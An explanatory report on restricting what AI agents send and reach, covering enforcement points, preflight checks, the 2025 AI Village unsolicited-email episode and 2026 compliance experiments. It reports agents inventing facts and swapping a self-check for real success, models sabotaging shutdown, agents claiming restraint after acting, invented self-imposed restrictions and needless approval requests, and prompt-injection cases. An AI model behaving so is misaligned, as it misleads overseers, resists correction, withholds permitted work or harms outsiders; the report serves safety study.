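# Limits on what AI agents may send and reach, and preflight checks that show agents those limits before they act

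## How an agent's actions reach the outside world, and where they can be limited

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task for a user by repeatedly calling tools. For example, it searches a mailbox, reads a web page or runs a program, then looks at the result and picks the next step. Some steps stay inside the agent's workspace, the folder or temporary machine where it does its work. Others have an external effect, meaning they change something outside the workspace, such as by sending an email, altering data in another company's system or publishing a software package. External effects are often hard or impossible to undo.

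Developers and operators therefore restrict what agents may send and which addresses they may reach. These restrictions range from a sentence in the agent's instructions to software that cuts the network connection. Developers and operators must also decide whether the agent learns of a restriction before it acts or only when an action fails.

A small office task is enough to show the machinery: "email the supplier and book the delivery."

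### From the request to the effect

To send an email, the model writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a recipient, a subject and a body. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model only emits this structured request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. That software, called the harness, works in a loop. It sends the model the conversation and a list of tools, runs the call the model makes, adds the result to the conversation and asks the model again, until the model stops requesting tools. The delivery task takes at least two calls, and probably more, because the agent first has to look up the supplier's address and the free slots.

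An operator can set the earliest limits through what the harness gives the model at the start. The operator can write an instruction such as "contact existing suppliers only" into the prompt. Such an instruction can cover anything that words can describe, including purpose and tone, but it can't block an action by itself. The operator can also leave out a tool. An agent without a mail-sending tool can draft a message but can't send it, unless it has another tool that can send mail, such as a shell (a tool that runs any command on the machine). For this reason, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a nonprofit that catalogs common software risks, recommends narrow tools over open-ended ones.

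After the model proposes a call and before the call runs, the harness has the most complete information about the action. It has the recipient, the text, the delivery date and the conversation that led up to them, and it can run the call, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. How much the harness can tell about an action depends on the tool, though. If the agent books by operating the carrier's website in a browser, the harness receives clicks and keystrokes rather than a booking it could apply a rule to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem a fuzzy security boundary. One remedy it describes, a system called ceLLMate, applies the rules to the web requests that leave the browser, because those requests show what the action is, whichever buttons the agent pressed.

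Some tools bypass the developer's harness. Anthropic runs its web search and web fetch tools on its own servers, and the call has usually finished by the time the response reaches the developer's application. The developer therefore has to set any limit when enabling the tool.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside programs, called servers. An operator can put another program between the agents and the servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies one that intercepts every tool call and response, applies a policy and limits the rate of calls. One set of rules can then cover many agents, but it doesn't apply to calls that take another route.

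The call then goes out over the network. Network egress control means rules on which outside addresses a program may contact. It is usually part of a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and network addresses available to a running program. A control at this point can read the traffic's destination but, if the traffic is encrypted, little of its contents. It can block a server that nobody approved, but it cannot distinguish a booking from a cancellation at the same carrier. Email is harder to limit this way because, when the agent sends through a mail provider, the address on the network is the provider's, whether the message is for the supplier or a stranger. MCP partly addresses this by letting a server mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header of the web request, where programs along the way can read it without parsing the body. The specification tells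 developers not to mark passwords or personal data in this way, so a recipient's address is presumably a poor candidate.

The last point is the service that makes the effect durable, such as the mail provider that accepts a message for delivery or the carrier that writes a booking into its database. The service can check which account is making the request and what its own records contain at that moment, for example whether the slot is still free or whether the account has used up its daily quota. It can also refuse a request regardless of which tool the agent used to make it, which no earlier point can guarantee. OWASP advises developers to put authorization here instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do. However, the service has no access to the user's intention, so a carrier would accept a properly authenticated booking for the wrong day.

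### Misjudgment and prompt injection

Operators have two reasons to limit an agent, and the reasons call for somewhat different limits.

The agent may make a mistake, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names, inventing an address, or treating a tentative date as confirmed. OWASP lists such mistakes, whether they come from a badly written prompt or a weak model, among the common triggers of damage. Nobody is working against the operator in these cases, and a clear instruction may well prevent the mistake.

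The other reason is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text in a web page, email or file and wrongly follows it as an instruction. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarizes a user's incoming mail through a plugin that can also send mail. An attacker's email leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) gives a similar case in which a user asks a coding assistant to set up a popular project, and the project's introductory file contains a line telling AI systems to download and run a program. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection against this, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

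Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that agents can be protected by training models to ignore instructions in whatever they read. First, agents need some of those instructions, such as a tool's documentation, which comes from outside and is supposed to change what the agent does. Second, a model that obeyed no outside instructions would still have to use outside data. If an attacker alters the supplier's contact page, the agent can copy the false address into its tool call and send the order there without disobeying anyone. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published in December 2025 by the British government's cyber security agency, the NCSC, takes a similar view. It compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them, and adds that language models are inherently confusable. It recommends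 reducing the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and reconsidering the use of a model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

An action's impact depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. A bad edit to a workspace file does little harm, because the harness can keep the old version and restore it before anyone else relies on the new one. An email leaves a copy in a mailbox that the sender does not control, and the recipient may read it and act on it within minutes. A package's publisher can delete the original, but not the copies that other people have downloaded and built into their own programs. The agent can cancel the delivery booking, but cancelling is a second external effect, and the carrier may charge for it or refuse.

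A request that only reads data can also be harmful. A web address can carry data, so an agent that fetches a page from an attacker's server may leak a secret in the address.

### Kinds of limits

A stated limit is a restriction that the agent knows about only from its prompt or a notice, and could ignore. Software outside the model applies an enforced limit, whatever the model decides. For example, the instruction "Do not write to anyone but the supplier" is a stated limit. The same restriction is enforced if a few lines of code compare the recipient with a list and drop the message when there is no match.

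According to Christodorescu and colleagues, a rule that developers train or prompt into a model holds only with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. They give the example of a hypothetical model that correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can search for the other 1%. Code that compares two strings applies its rule every time. Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection in email agents*, a guide from a vendor of email software, recommends that the model propose actions and deterministic code decide which of them to execute. Stated limits are still useful, because no string comparison can check whether a message is considerate, or whether the supplier has already had three reminders this week in slightly different words. An operator can give such questions to a second model that reviews the first one's calls. That limit sits outside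 the agent, but it too holds only with some probability.

The principles behind enforced limits are older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected them for computers shared by many users. One principle is refusal by default, which means that a system allows an action only if something permits it. An allowlist applies this principle by naming the permitted recipients, domains or actions, and the system refuses everything else. A blocklist names the forbidden ones, and the system allows the rest. The argument for an allowlist is that its omissions are easier to notice. If its author forgets an entry, the system refuses something legitimate and someone complains. If an entry is missing from a blocklist, the system allows an action it should have refused, and in normal use perhaps nobody notices.

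A list of allowed addresses can also block legitimate messages. Suppose a supplier hands a delivery to a subcontractor and asks the agent to write to the subcontractor, whose address is not on the list. Refusing that message is a false denial, because the action was legitimate and the task needed it.

Another of the 1975 principles is least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the permissions the job requires. An agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a website where programmers keep code and task lists). The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. The system could erase the agent's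 context and write a new policy from scratch, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned, or it could adjust the old policy while untrusted text is still in the context. It is also often unclear who should write the policy.

In practice, operators use coarser limits. For the mail assistant with the overpowered plugin, OWASP proposes a read-only plugin, a read-only login to the mail service, or requiring the user to review each draft and press "send". Any of these would have stopped the forwarding. OWASP also mentions limiting the sending rate, which does not prevent the attack but gives people time to notice it. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first and excessive agency third.

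The rule about pressing "send" is an example of escalation, in which the system passes the decision to a human instead of allowing or refusing the action automatically. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a similar idea, "prescript", as a rule that allows for human judgment before access. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the application show that person the arguments first. Escalation suits actions that can't be decided from a list, like the message to the subcontractor. It takes up people's attention, so it works best for a small share of actions. Nylas, a vendor, estimates that roughly 5 to 10 percent of actions need approval, though the share will surely vary with the job.

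### Four ways for an agent to learn a limit

An enforced limit works whether or not the agent knows about it, but the agent bases its plans on what it knows. It can learn about a limit in four ways.

Someone can tell the agent about a limit in advance, usually in the prompt. This takes a few words and lets the agent plan the whole task around the limit. But the wording may be vague, or out of date if the operator changed the enforced limit and forgot to update the prompt.

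Another way to show an agent its limits is to list only the tools it may use. Under MCP, a client requests a list of tools from a server, and the server can return only those that the caller's credentials allow. An agent that finds a tool for reading mail but none for sending it learns from the list that it can't send mail. This method is coarse, because a list of tools shows which kinds of action are available but usually not which recipients or amounts are acceptable. It also gives no reason for a missing tool, so the agent can't tell whether the action is prohibited or the tool was never built.

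A preflight check is a more exact way for an agent to learn whether a particular action would be allowed. It is a query without side effects, asking, for example, whether an account may book a delivery for Thursday at a given price. The check requires an extra exchange, and the answer applies only to the moment of asking. The system must still run an enforcement check on the action itself to decide whether it takes effect.

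The word "preflight" has an older, narrower meaning in web browsers. Before a script on one website can send certain kinds of request to another site, such as one to delete data, the browser sends a harmless OPTIONS request. This lists the method and headers the real request would use, and the browser sends the real request only if the server's response permits them. MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, a reference page for web developers, explains that requests resembling an ordinary form submission skip this step. The browser may reuse a response for a limited time, which is five seconds unless the server sets another value. The preflight carries no login credentials, so approval applies to the website and the type of request, not to what a particular user may do. If the exchange fails, the browser tells the script only that an error occurred.

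Finally, the agent can try the action and have the system refuse it. The denial message may be a bare error, or it may include the rule and a way to satisfy it. MCP separates malformed requests, which a model can seldom fix, from errors in running the tool, which should include information the model can use to correct itself and try again. A refusal reflects the rule actually in force, but it comes late, which can itself cause harm in a task with several steps. If the agent emails the supplier to announce a Thursday delivery and the carrier's system then refuses the booking, the supplier will still expect the delivery, even though the limit worked as intended.

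## The AI Village emails of 2025: a limit added to the prompt after complaints

The AI Village is an experiment in which a group of AI agents work on a goal for days or weeks while anyone can watch online. For most of 2025, its agents could email anyone. The organisers restricted this in late December, after recipients complained. Because the project publishes its agents' logs, outsiders could reconstruct what happened almost minute by minute.

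Sage, an American nonprofit, runs the Village through AI Digest, an initiative that tracks what AI systems can do. The project began in April 2025 with four agents and the goal of raising money for charity. Shoshannah Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that by the end of the year the organisers had given 16 goals to 19 models and were running 11 agents at once. She argues that the project is useful because ordinary benchmarks test narrow skills and don't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal.

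Each agent has its own Linux computer, on which it may install any program, and a Google Workspace account that includes Gmail. The project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, explains in *How the AI Village works* that the model chooses an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates, and the Village's server performs it and returns a screenshot. Most of the agents therefore send email by clicking through Gmail in a browser, as a person would, so the harness has no recipient field to check.

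### The outreach emails of autumn 2025

According to AI Digest's timeline, the organisers asked the agents on 20 October 2025 to reduce global poverty as much as they could. On 3 November they asked for a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then a word game, and emailed NGOs, game journalists and podcast hosts to promote both.

Four agents running Anthropic's Claude models attempted about 300 of these emails in two weeks, as Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. (The article originally gave 300 as the number sent.)

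Heifer International, the only NGO that answered, turned down the benefits tool in two replies. But one agent told the others that the charity had validated the tool, and within tens of emails the agents were writing that Heifer was deploying it globally. The agents also invented testimonials from teachers for the game. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, and she doesn't mention any attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model with a clean record, but it wrote only seven emails.

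The invented addresses protected strangers more than any rule did, but that protection would last only until the agents learned to look up real ones.

### The email to Rob Pike

On 22 December Binksmith gave the ten agents a new goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces his message.

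The agents mostly chose to send thank-you emails. A Claude model wrote AI Digest's summary of the week, which warns of possible inaccuracies, so its figures are approximate. It lists 11 emails from Claude Opus 4.5 and 24 from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first day, and a total of 157 acts by Christmas Day. By then, the only confirmed positive reply had come from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents had substituted a test that didn't require a response from the recipient. Under this test, which they called "Law M", they checked that Gmail displayed "Message sent" and that the email appeared in the Sent folder.

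The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, extracted the relevant log entries from the data behind the Village's replay page. By 18:37 UTC on 25 December, Opus 4.5 had found the email address of Rob Pike, who helped design the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. It found the address through a commit (a recorded code change) in Go's public GitHub repository. Adding ".patch" to a commit's URL shows a version that includes the author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. The agent typed the address into Gmail's "To" field, and then its session ended.

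In the next session, the agent typed the subject line. By 18:42 it had used a program that simulates keystrokes to enter six paragraphs of thanks, and had noted that it still needed to check the text, click "Send" and complete Law M. At 18:43, about six minutes after it reported finding the address, it reported success, with the Sent folder up from 58 messages to 59.

Within the previous half hour, the same agent had thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also created programming languages. It was now considering Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson. If AI Digest's summary is right, Haiku 4.5 had already written to Eich and Torvalds the day before, so even a limit of one email per recipient would have prevented a second email to them only if it counted emails from all the agents.

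The email to Pike named the model and the project, and it included a notice that the reader was dealing with an AI system and that the project publishes such conversations by default. Pike responded with a furious public post about the resources that the AI industry consumes and about machines thanking him for striving for simpler software. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov wrote back to the Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked for confirmation that the agent had raised the matter with the others.

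It is unclear when the agents read those replies. AI Digest's summary puts both at 18:10 on 25 December, but the agent's own log shows that the email to van Rossum went out at 18:28. The summary also quotes an agent's remark that the complaints supported "Adam's new policy", which suggests that the agents read them on the 26th. Recipients' replies are an unreliable way to restrain the agents, because they come after the email has been sent and, as Binksmith notes, the agents often don't read incoming mail.

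### Where a limit could have applied

The earliest opportunity to set a limit was in the goal message, which set a goal of as many acts as possible and did not restrict who could receive them. Another was when the agents searched for the address, but blocking GitHub would have disrupted their work, because they keep all their projects there.

The unfinished email offered a better chance for a check. It sat in Gmail across several sessions, and by 18:42 it had a recipient, a subject and a full text. Someone approving outgoing mail before it was sent could have judged it from that draft alone. The agent did check at the end, but only whether the email had gone out.

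Gmail had the recipient's address when the agent clicked "Send", so an allowlist of recipients enforced in Gmail would have blocked the email to Pike. Some products for email agents use such allowlists.

Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor remedy because the organisers could disable the agents' accounts. He reconsidered because an agent with a browser and open internet access can register for a free webmail account. That is a good reason to have an instruction as well, but a weak argument against a software limit on the accounts the agents already had. Opus 4.5 sent the email to Pike from its Village account, and the published log contains no sign that it would have looked for a way round a refusal.

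### The new rule and the dispute over consent

In a reply that Willison added to his article, Binksmith wrote that the organisers had updated the agents' prompt for that day's run, 26 December, to tell them not to send unsolicited email, and had also messaged them the same instruction. He said the agents were complying so far and had completely changed their approach.

According to AI Digest's summary, the rule barred agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first, and they responded by preparing contributions to open-source projects. Thirty-seven minutes later, Binksmith extended the ban to GitHub comments and pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers have to review. The agents had not broken the original rule, which covered only email, but the organisers were concerned about unwanted demands on strangers' time. An enforced limit on email alone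 would have left the same gap. Because the limit was a stated instruction, Binksmith could at least close the gap with one more message.

The agents then built a web form for people to request help and asked Binksmith to approve it. The form did not go ahead that day because he had not answered by the end of the run.

Willison expects agents to make mistakes, but he finds it irresponsible to let them send unsolicited email to real people without human review, because this takes up the time of people who had nothing to do with the experiment. He thinks a human should decide whether to contact a stranger. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, da_grift_shift, compared the emails to a University of Minnesota study in which researchers sent deliberately faulty code to Linux maintainers who did not know about the study. The comparison is only partly fair, since the Village's emails named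 the project and did not hide that an AI had written them. But their recipients, like the maintainers, had no chance to decline before they were involved.

Consent is a separate reason to limit agents, because it applies even when an agent makes no mistake and nobody has attacked it. The email to Pike went to the right person, and Willison doesn't report any factual errors in it. An email from a more accurate model would have been just as unwelcome. A limit based on consent therefore has to depend on the relationship between sender and recipient. Software can check part of that, such as whether the recipient has ever written to the agent, but it can't easily check whether a stranger would welcome an email from an agent.

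Binksmith defends the project as an attempt to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise store or organising an event, which they can't do without contact with the outside world. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Tom Hawking quotes him as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. Binksmith expected the emails to waste very little of anyone's time, but he conceded that the organisers should probably have changed the prompt sooner, when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty. They had time to do so, since Tekofsky's article about the 300 attempts appeared on 21 November, almost five weeks before the email to Pike.

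His argument justifies giving the agents email accounts, but not letting them send unreviewed messages to strangers. If the organisers had held each draft for approval, they would still have learned that the agents chose to thank famous programmers, how they found the addresses and how they counted success. They would have missed the recipients' reactions, but those came from people who had never agreed to take part. The burden of each email is small, but it adds up when a single agent could send dozens in a day.

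### The rules since December 2025

The restriction was broader by April 2026, when the agents held another charity fundraiser. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*, a post published under the name of a Village agent, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), quotes a directive from Binksmith against unsolicited outreach to humans, including posts on "websites that haven't expressed their interest in you posting there". The agent wrote that it had cancelled a planned campaign on a forum for entrepreneurs and the group was focusing on sites that welcome AI agents or where it already had a presence.

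The fundraiser made $510, down from about $2,000 the year before, but that difference does not measure the rule's effect. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to a smaller human audience and does not mention the rule. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the ban on cold contact did make outreach harder. She adds that the agents put more effort into proving their campaign was trustworthy than into reaching donors by the means they still had.

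The organisers have since described a more elaborate procedure. According to Binksmith, an agent that wants to contact a real person, or post on a website meant for humans, must first submit the recipient and the content through a tool called "request outreach approval", and the organisers approve or deny the request. They approve outreach that should provide substantial value to the recipient, because they had found that agents often overestimated this value or ignored it. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AI systems outside the Village. A later copy of these rules in the AI Village newsletter, from when the agents ran eight hours a day, matches on all these points.

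This largely meets Willison's demand for human review, but it does not obtain the recipient's consent. The organisers instead estimate whether a stranger would welcome the message.

The request works like a preflight check that a person answers. After a denial, the organisers prompt the agent not to go ahead, but the agent still has its Gmail account and browser. Binksmith describes no enforcement check on the message itself, and the project's published descriptions mention no software that would stop an agent from sending without a request or despite a denial. As described, the rule is therefore still a stated limit. The organisers have not published figures on how often their agents follow it, although researchers have measured compliance with stated limits in other settings.

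## Experiments on whether agents keep to limits they are only told about

A stated limit like the Village's outreach rule works only if the agents follow it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents do so when nobody is trying to trick them. Agents mostly complied when clearly told not to take a particular action, but the rate depended heavily on the model and on how the model learned of the limit.

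### A notice at the login

A server usually can't distinguish an agent from the person whose credentials it uses, so the server's owner has no simple way to tell agents to stay away. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard notice for this purpose, the Recuse Signal. The notice prohibits automated access and asks any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator, but it doesn't block anything. It is modeled on robots.txt, a file that websites use to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay out of certain areas, and that crawlers can ignore.

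Munirathinam tested the notice by asking agents to check how full a server's main disk was and report the percentage. The login worked and the job changed nothing, so the notice was the only reason not to do it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are now several generations old, had one tool for connecting to the server and another for running a command. The notice appeared on connection, so the log shows whether a model tried to run anything after receiving it. Munirathinam also gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was tested as a finished product.

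With the notice in place, each OpenAI model withdrew in all five of its runs, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its two. When Munirathinam suppressed the notice, the OpenAI models completed the check every time, so the notice had made them withdraw.

In the Claude Code runs, the login returned the notice and the output of the disk command together, so the agent had already run the command when it first saw the notice. Munirathinam still counted these runs as withdrawals because the agent then stopped, reported the notice and declined to continue. That is a fair reading of the agent's behaviour, but the notice would have come too late to prevent a harmful command, such as one that deleted files.

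Five runs are too few for a reliable rate. In a larger round of 20 runs per model, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times, or 82.5 percent across the four models. Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced garbled output in most runs and did not reach the notice. In the three runs where it did reach the notice, it went ahead. These figures count attempted commands, whether or not they ran. Many of GPT-4o's did not run, because the test software allowed only a short list of read-only commands.

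The notice also has two milder forms, one that asks agents to slow down and one that is purely advisory. In the 176 runs where agents saw one of these, none withdrew in response, so the agents weren't just reacting to an official-looking line. But they didn't do what the milder notices asked either. The request to slow down had no measurable effect, although the job often takes a single command, which leaves little to slow down. No agent passed the advisory notice on to its operator.

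Munirathinam then tested whether agents would stop partway through a job. Each agent was running a longer health check of the server and received an order to halt after its first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it came at the end of a command's output, and when it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Munirathinam concedes that a model that runs two more read-only commands and then reports the order may be wrapping up rather than defying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the worst record of the four models at the login, stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order came in a command's output. An operator therefore can't predict how a model will respond to one kind of notice from how it responded to another.

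A harness can enforce the halt by scanning every tool result for a halt order and ending the loop when it finds one. In a further test on six models, this scan stopped all 120 runs, as its design guarantees. Without the scan, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs.

### When the prompt and the server disagree

In some runs, the prompt also said that the server's owner had authorized the disk check. GPT-4o, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, then went ahead in four of five runs, while GPT-4o mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time. One Claude Code agent explained that it had weighed this claim against the notice and regarded the server as "the authoritative source at the point of access".

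Which response was right depends on whether the owner had authorized the job, which none of the agents could check. If the owner had, GPT-4o was right to do it, as Munirathinam suggests, and Claude Code's refusal was a false denial that came from the agent. But anyone can type that the owner has given permission, including an attacker who gets text into the agent's prompt. An agent that gives more weight to the server is harder to fool with such a claim, but easier to fool with a false notice, which whoever controls a server could display to keep agents from doing legitimate work.

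The experiment had too few runs to establish how either product usually settles such conflicts. But it shows that two agents with the same instructions and the same notice can settle them differently, which is a problem for an owner who wants to admit one agent and keep out the rest.

It seems better to settle the matter outside the model. Munirathinam also built a version of the notice for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. That version has a list of exempt accounts, and in a trial an exempt administrator never saw the notice. An owner who wants an agent to check the disk could add its account to such a list. The server could then verify the authorization, and the agent would have only one instruction to follow.

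### Approvals and refusals

Besides giving all agents a general notice, people set limits one action at a time, by approving or rejecting what an agent proposes. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents follow those decisions in a simulated online shop, where agents cancel orders, exchange goods and change addresses. They wrote 100 situations and ran each one twice per model, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models, GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, were much newer than Munirathinam's.

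Agents in this test were told about the rejections, but no software enforced them. If a model had called the tool for a rejected cancellation, the test's copy of the shop would have cancelled the order. The researchers judged the outcome from the shop's records rather than from the agent's account of its actions.

None of the 300 rejected actions took effect. The agents completed 293 of the 300 approved actions. DeepSeek's model completed all 100 of its approved actions, Claude Haiku 97 and GPT-6.1-Sol 96. The result on rejections is encouraging, but with 100 cases per model it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7 percent.

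In all seven failures, the agent left permitted work unfinished. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. In another, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. Claude Haiku twice asked for further confirmation and once lost track of an approved exchange when the conversation changed topic. One of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures is arguably good behaviour, because the agent had found a price difference and held off so that the customer would know about it first. In every case the missing action was still possible, and the researchers carried it out themselves on a copy of the shop.

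Deng and colleagues explain the asymmetry by noting that an agent can respect a rejection by simply not making one call, while to complete an approval it may have to remember several turns later which orders were approved and which of those remain. A further 3,300 runs contained only approvals, so they add nothing to the evidence that agents respect rejections. Agents completed 3,232 of these runs, nearly the same rate as before, and GPT-6.1-Sol accounted for 44 of the 68 failures.

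Restating exactly which action the person had approved seemed to help. On one set of tasks, it raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 of 150 to all 150. But the gain came from three tasks, and Claude Haiku showed no clear improvement.

The software around the model can also fail to carry out a user's decision. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, sometimes recorded an approval after a pause but did not put the approved step back in its schedule, so half of 672 approved actions never happened. Carrying out a rejected action is more dangerous. Deng and colleagues examined 59 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and found four that carried out the action after the user had clicked "Reject". Three of them did not check the user's answer before sending a customer a reply, queueing a video or publishing a post. An operator could easily mistake the approval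 step in such a workflow for an enforced limit.

### Separating restraint from refusing everything

For comparison, Deng and colleagues ran a policy of refusing every request. It prevented all 300 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones, while a policy of always acting did the reverse. A test of restraint therefore needs matching cases in which the agent should act, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

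In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such pairs. The second task in each pair differs from the first only in one detail that makes it wrong to act, such as missing information, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent earns credit for the pair only if it does the first task and refuses or asks a question in the second. Always acting or always refusing scores zero, and guessing at random has an expected score of at most 25 percent.

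Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5 percent of 263 pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should have done and 59.1 percent of those they should have declined. Only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better, though Liu and colleagues found that models often improved at tasks without improving at restraint.

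Many agents noticed the problem too late. When a user asked to cancel a flight and book a new one with contradictory requirements, seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74 percent of the failures happened after the agent had received the crucial information from a tool. In another 115 runs, or 2.6 percent, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back, so an operator who relied on its report would have believed that the limit had worked.

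These scores are worse than the results from the simulated shop, where agents respected every rejection, but the tasks were different. In the shop, a person had just rejected a specific action, while in the benchmark nobody had set a limit and the agent had to work out for itself that it should stop. The models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives operators a reason to write down the limits they care about instead of trusting the agent to infer them. The AI Village agents fit the same pattern, since they emailed strangers until a prompt told them not to.

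### Wrong notes about permissions

An agent that follows what it has been told may also act on wrong information. This matters most in long tasks, where the agent relies on notes from earlier sessions. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a personal assistant's work over 60 days, with problems such as an insurer that lists a paid premium as unpaid. In one experiment, they gave the model Qwen3-Max a false note about its permissions.

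The actual rules allowed the agent to ask people questions but not to commit the user to anything. The note wrongly extended the limit on commitments to all contact: "No contact permitted: approval for a preference-bearing commitment is still missing." The researchers ran each of six situations ten times with each version of the note. With the false note, the agent sent a permitted question in only 5 of 60 runs. With a reworded note that had the same meaning, it did so in 8 of 60. When the agent instead read that a question is not a commitment, it asked in all 60.

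In 360 other runs, the rules did forbid contact, the notes correctly reflected this, and the agent never tried to contact the people concerned. Correct notes therefore restored useful work without any visible loss of restraint. But where contact was allowed, the note told the agent so outright, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the distinction alone. It also doesn't show that the questions would have solved the user's problem, because each run ended soon afterwards.

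A second arrangement worked fairly well even with the false note still in place. The agent first saw an instruction to wait for a receipt, then the note, then the records, and finally a statement that the receipt had arrived and the wait was over. It then asked its question in 51 of 60 runs with the original wording and 49 with the reworded note. The researchers had changed both the order of the material and the explicit release, so it is unclear which of them helped. (Notices that a permission has changed raise problems of their own, which come up later.)

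The researchers wrote those notes themselves, but agents also invent restrictions. In the main part of the study, Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failures and attributed 18.9 percent mainly to limits the agents had imposed on themselves. The share was 29.8 percent for a newer Qwen model and 2.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which ran on different software. In one case, the Qwen model asked for a rent review, and the system rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the procedure. The agent guessed that a record was missing, although the rejection didn't require one, and saved a note to retry once it appeared. Five days later, it reported that it hadn't retried because no such record had arrived.

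Vague instructions seem to encourage this. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) finds that the summaries agents write when they hand over unfinished work sometimes contain restrictions nobody had set. Many of these came from one sentence in the prompt, "Some actions need approval", which left the agents to guess which actions it meant. Rewording that sentence cut the share of summaries with an invented restriction from 5.0 to 1.8 percent. In a repeat with other tasks, the share fell from 1.8 to 0.3 percent. Agents also asked less often for approvals they didn't need.

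### Pressure and prompt injection

For ordinary tasks, these experiments support stating limits clearly. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, and most of the models respected an explicit refusal most of the time, particularly if it named the action and came before the agent started. The results for the login notice varied so much that operators still have to test the particular model they use.

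There is much less evidence about agents under pressure. Deng and colleagues added pressure to six of their situations, such as an urgent shipment or an older message in the conversation that had given broader consent. The agents obeyed all 72 rejections and carried out the action in all 72 matching approvals. But the pressure was mild, and the person's final decision was always explicit. Nobody argued with the agent or pretended to be the person in charge.

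Results have been worse when the task conflicted more strongly with the limit. Munirathinam cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which a model received notice partway through its work that its environment would shut down before it could finish. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, in up to 97 percent of runs, despite instructions to allow it.

Agents can also break a stated limit without any pressure to do so. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes small models that first handled an item with a proper approval and then released a similar one that had none. One model reported that two large refunds had a manager's approval when only the first did. In long tasks the limit may disappear, because many harnesses replace older parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies how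 these summaries leave out users' side conditions, such as a request to draft emails but never send them.

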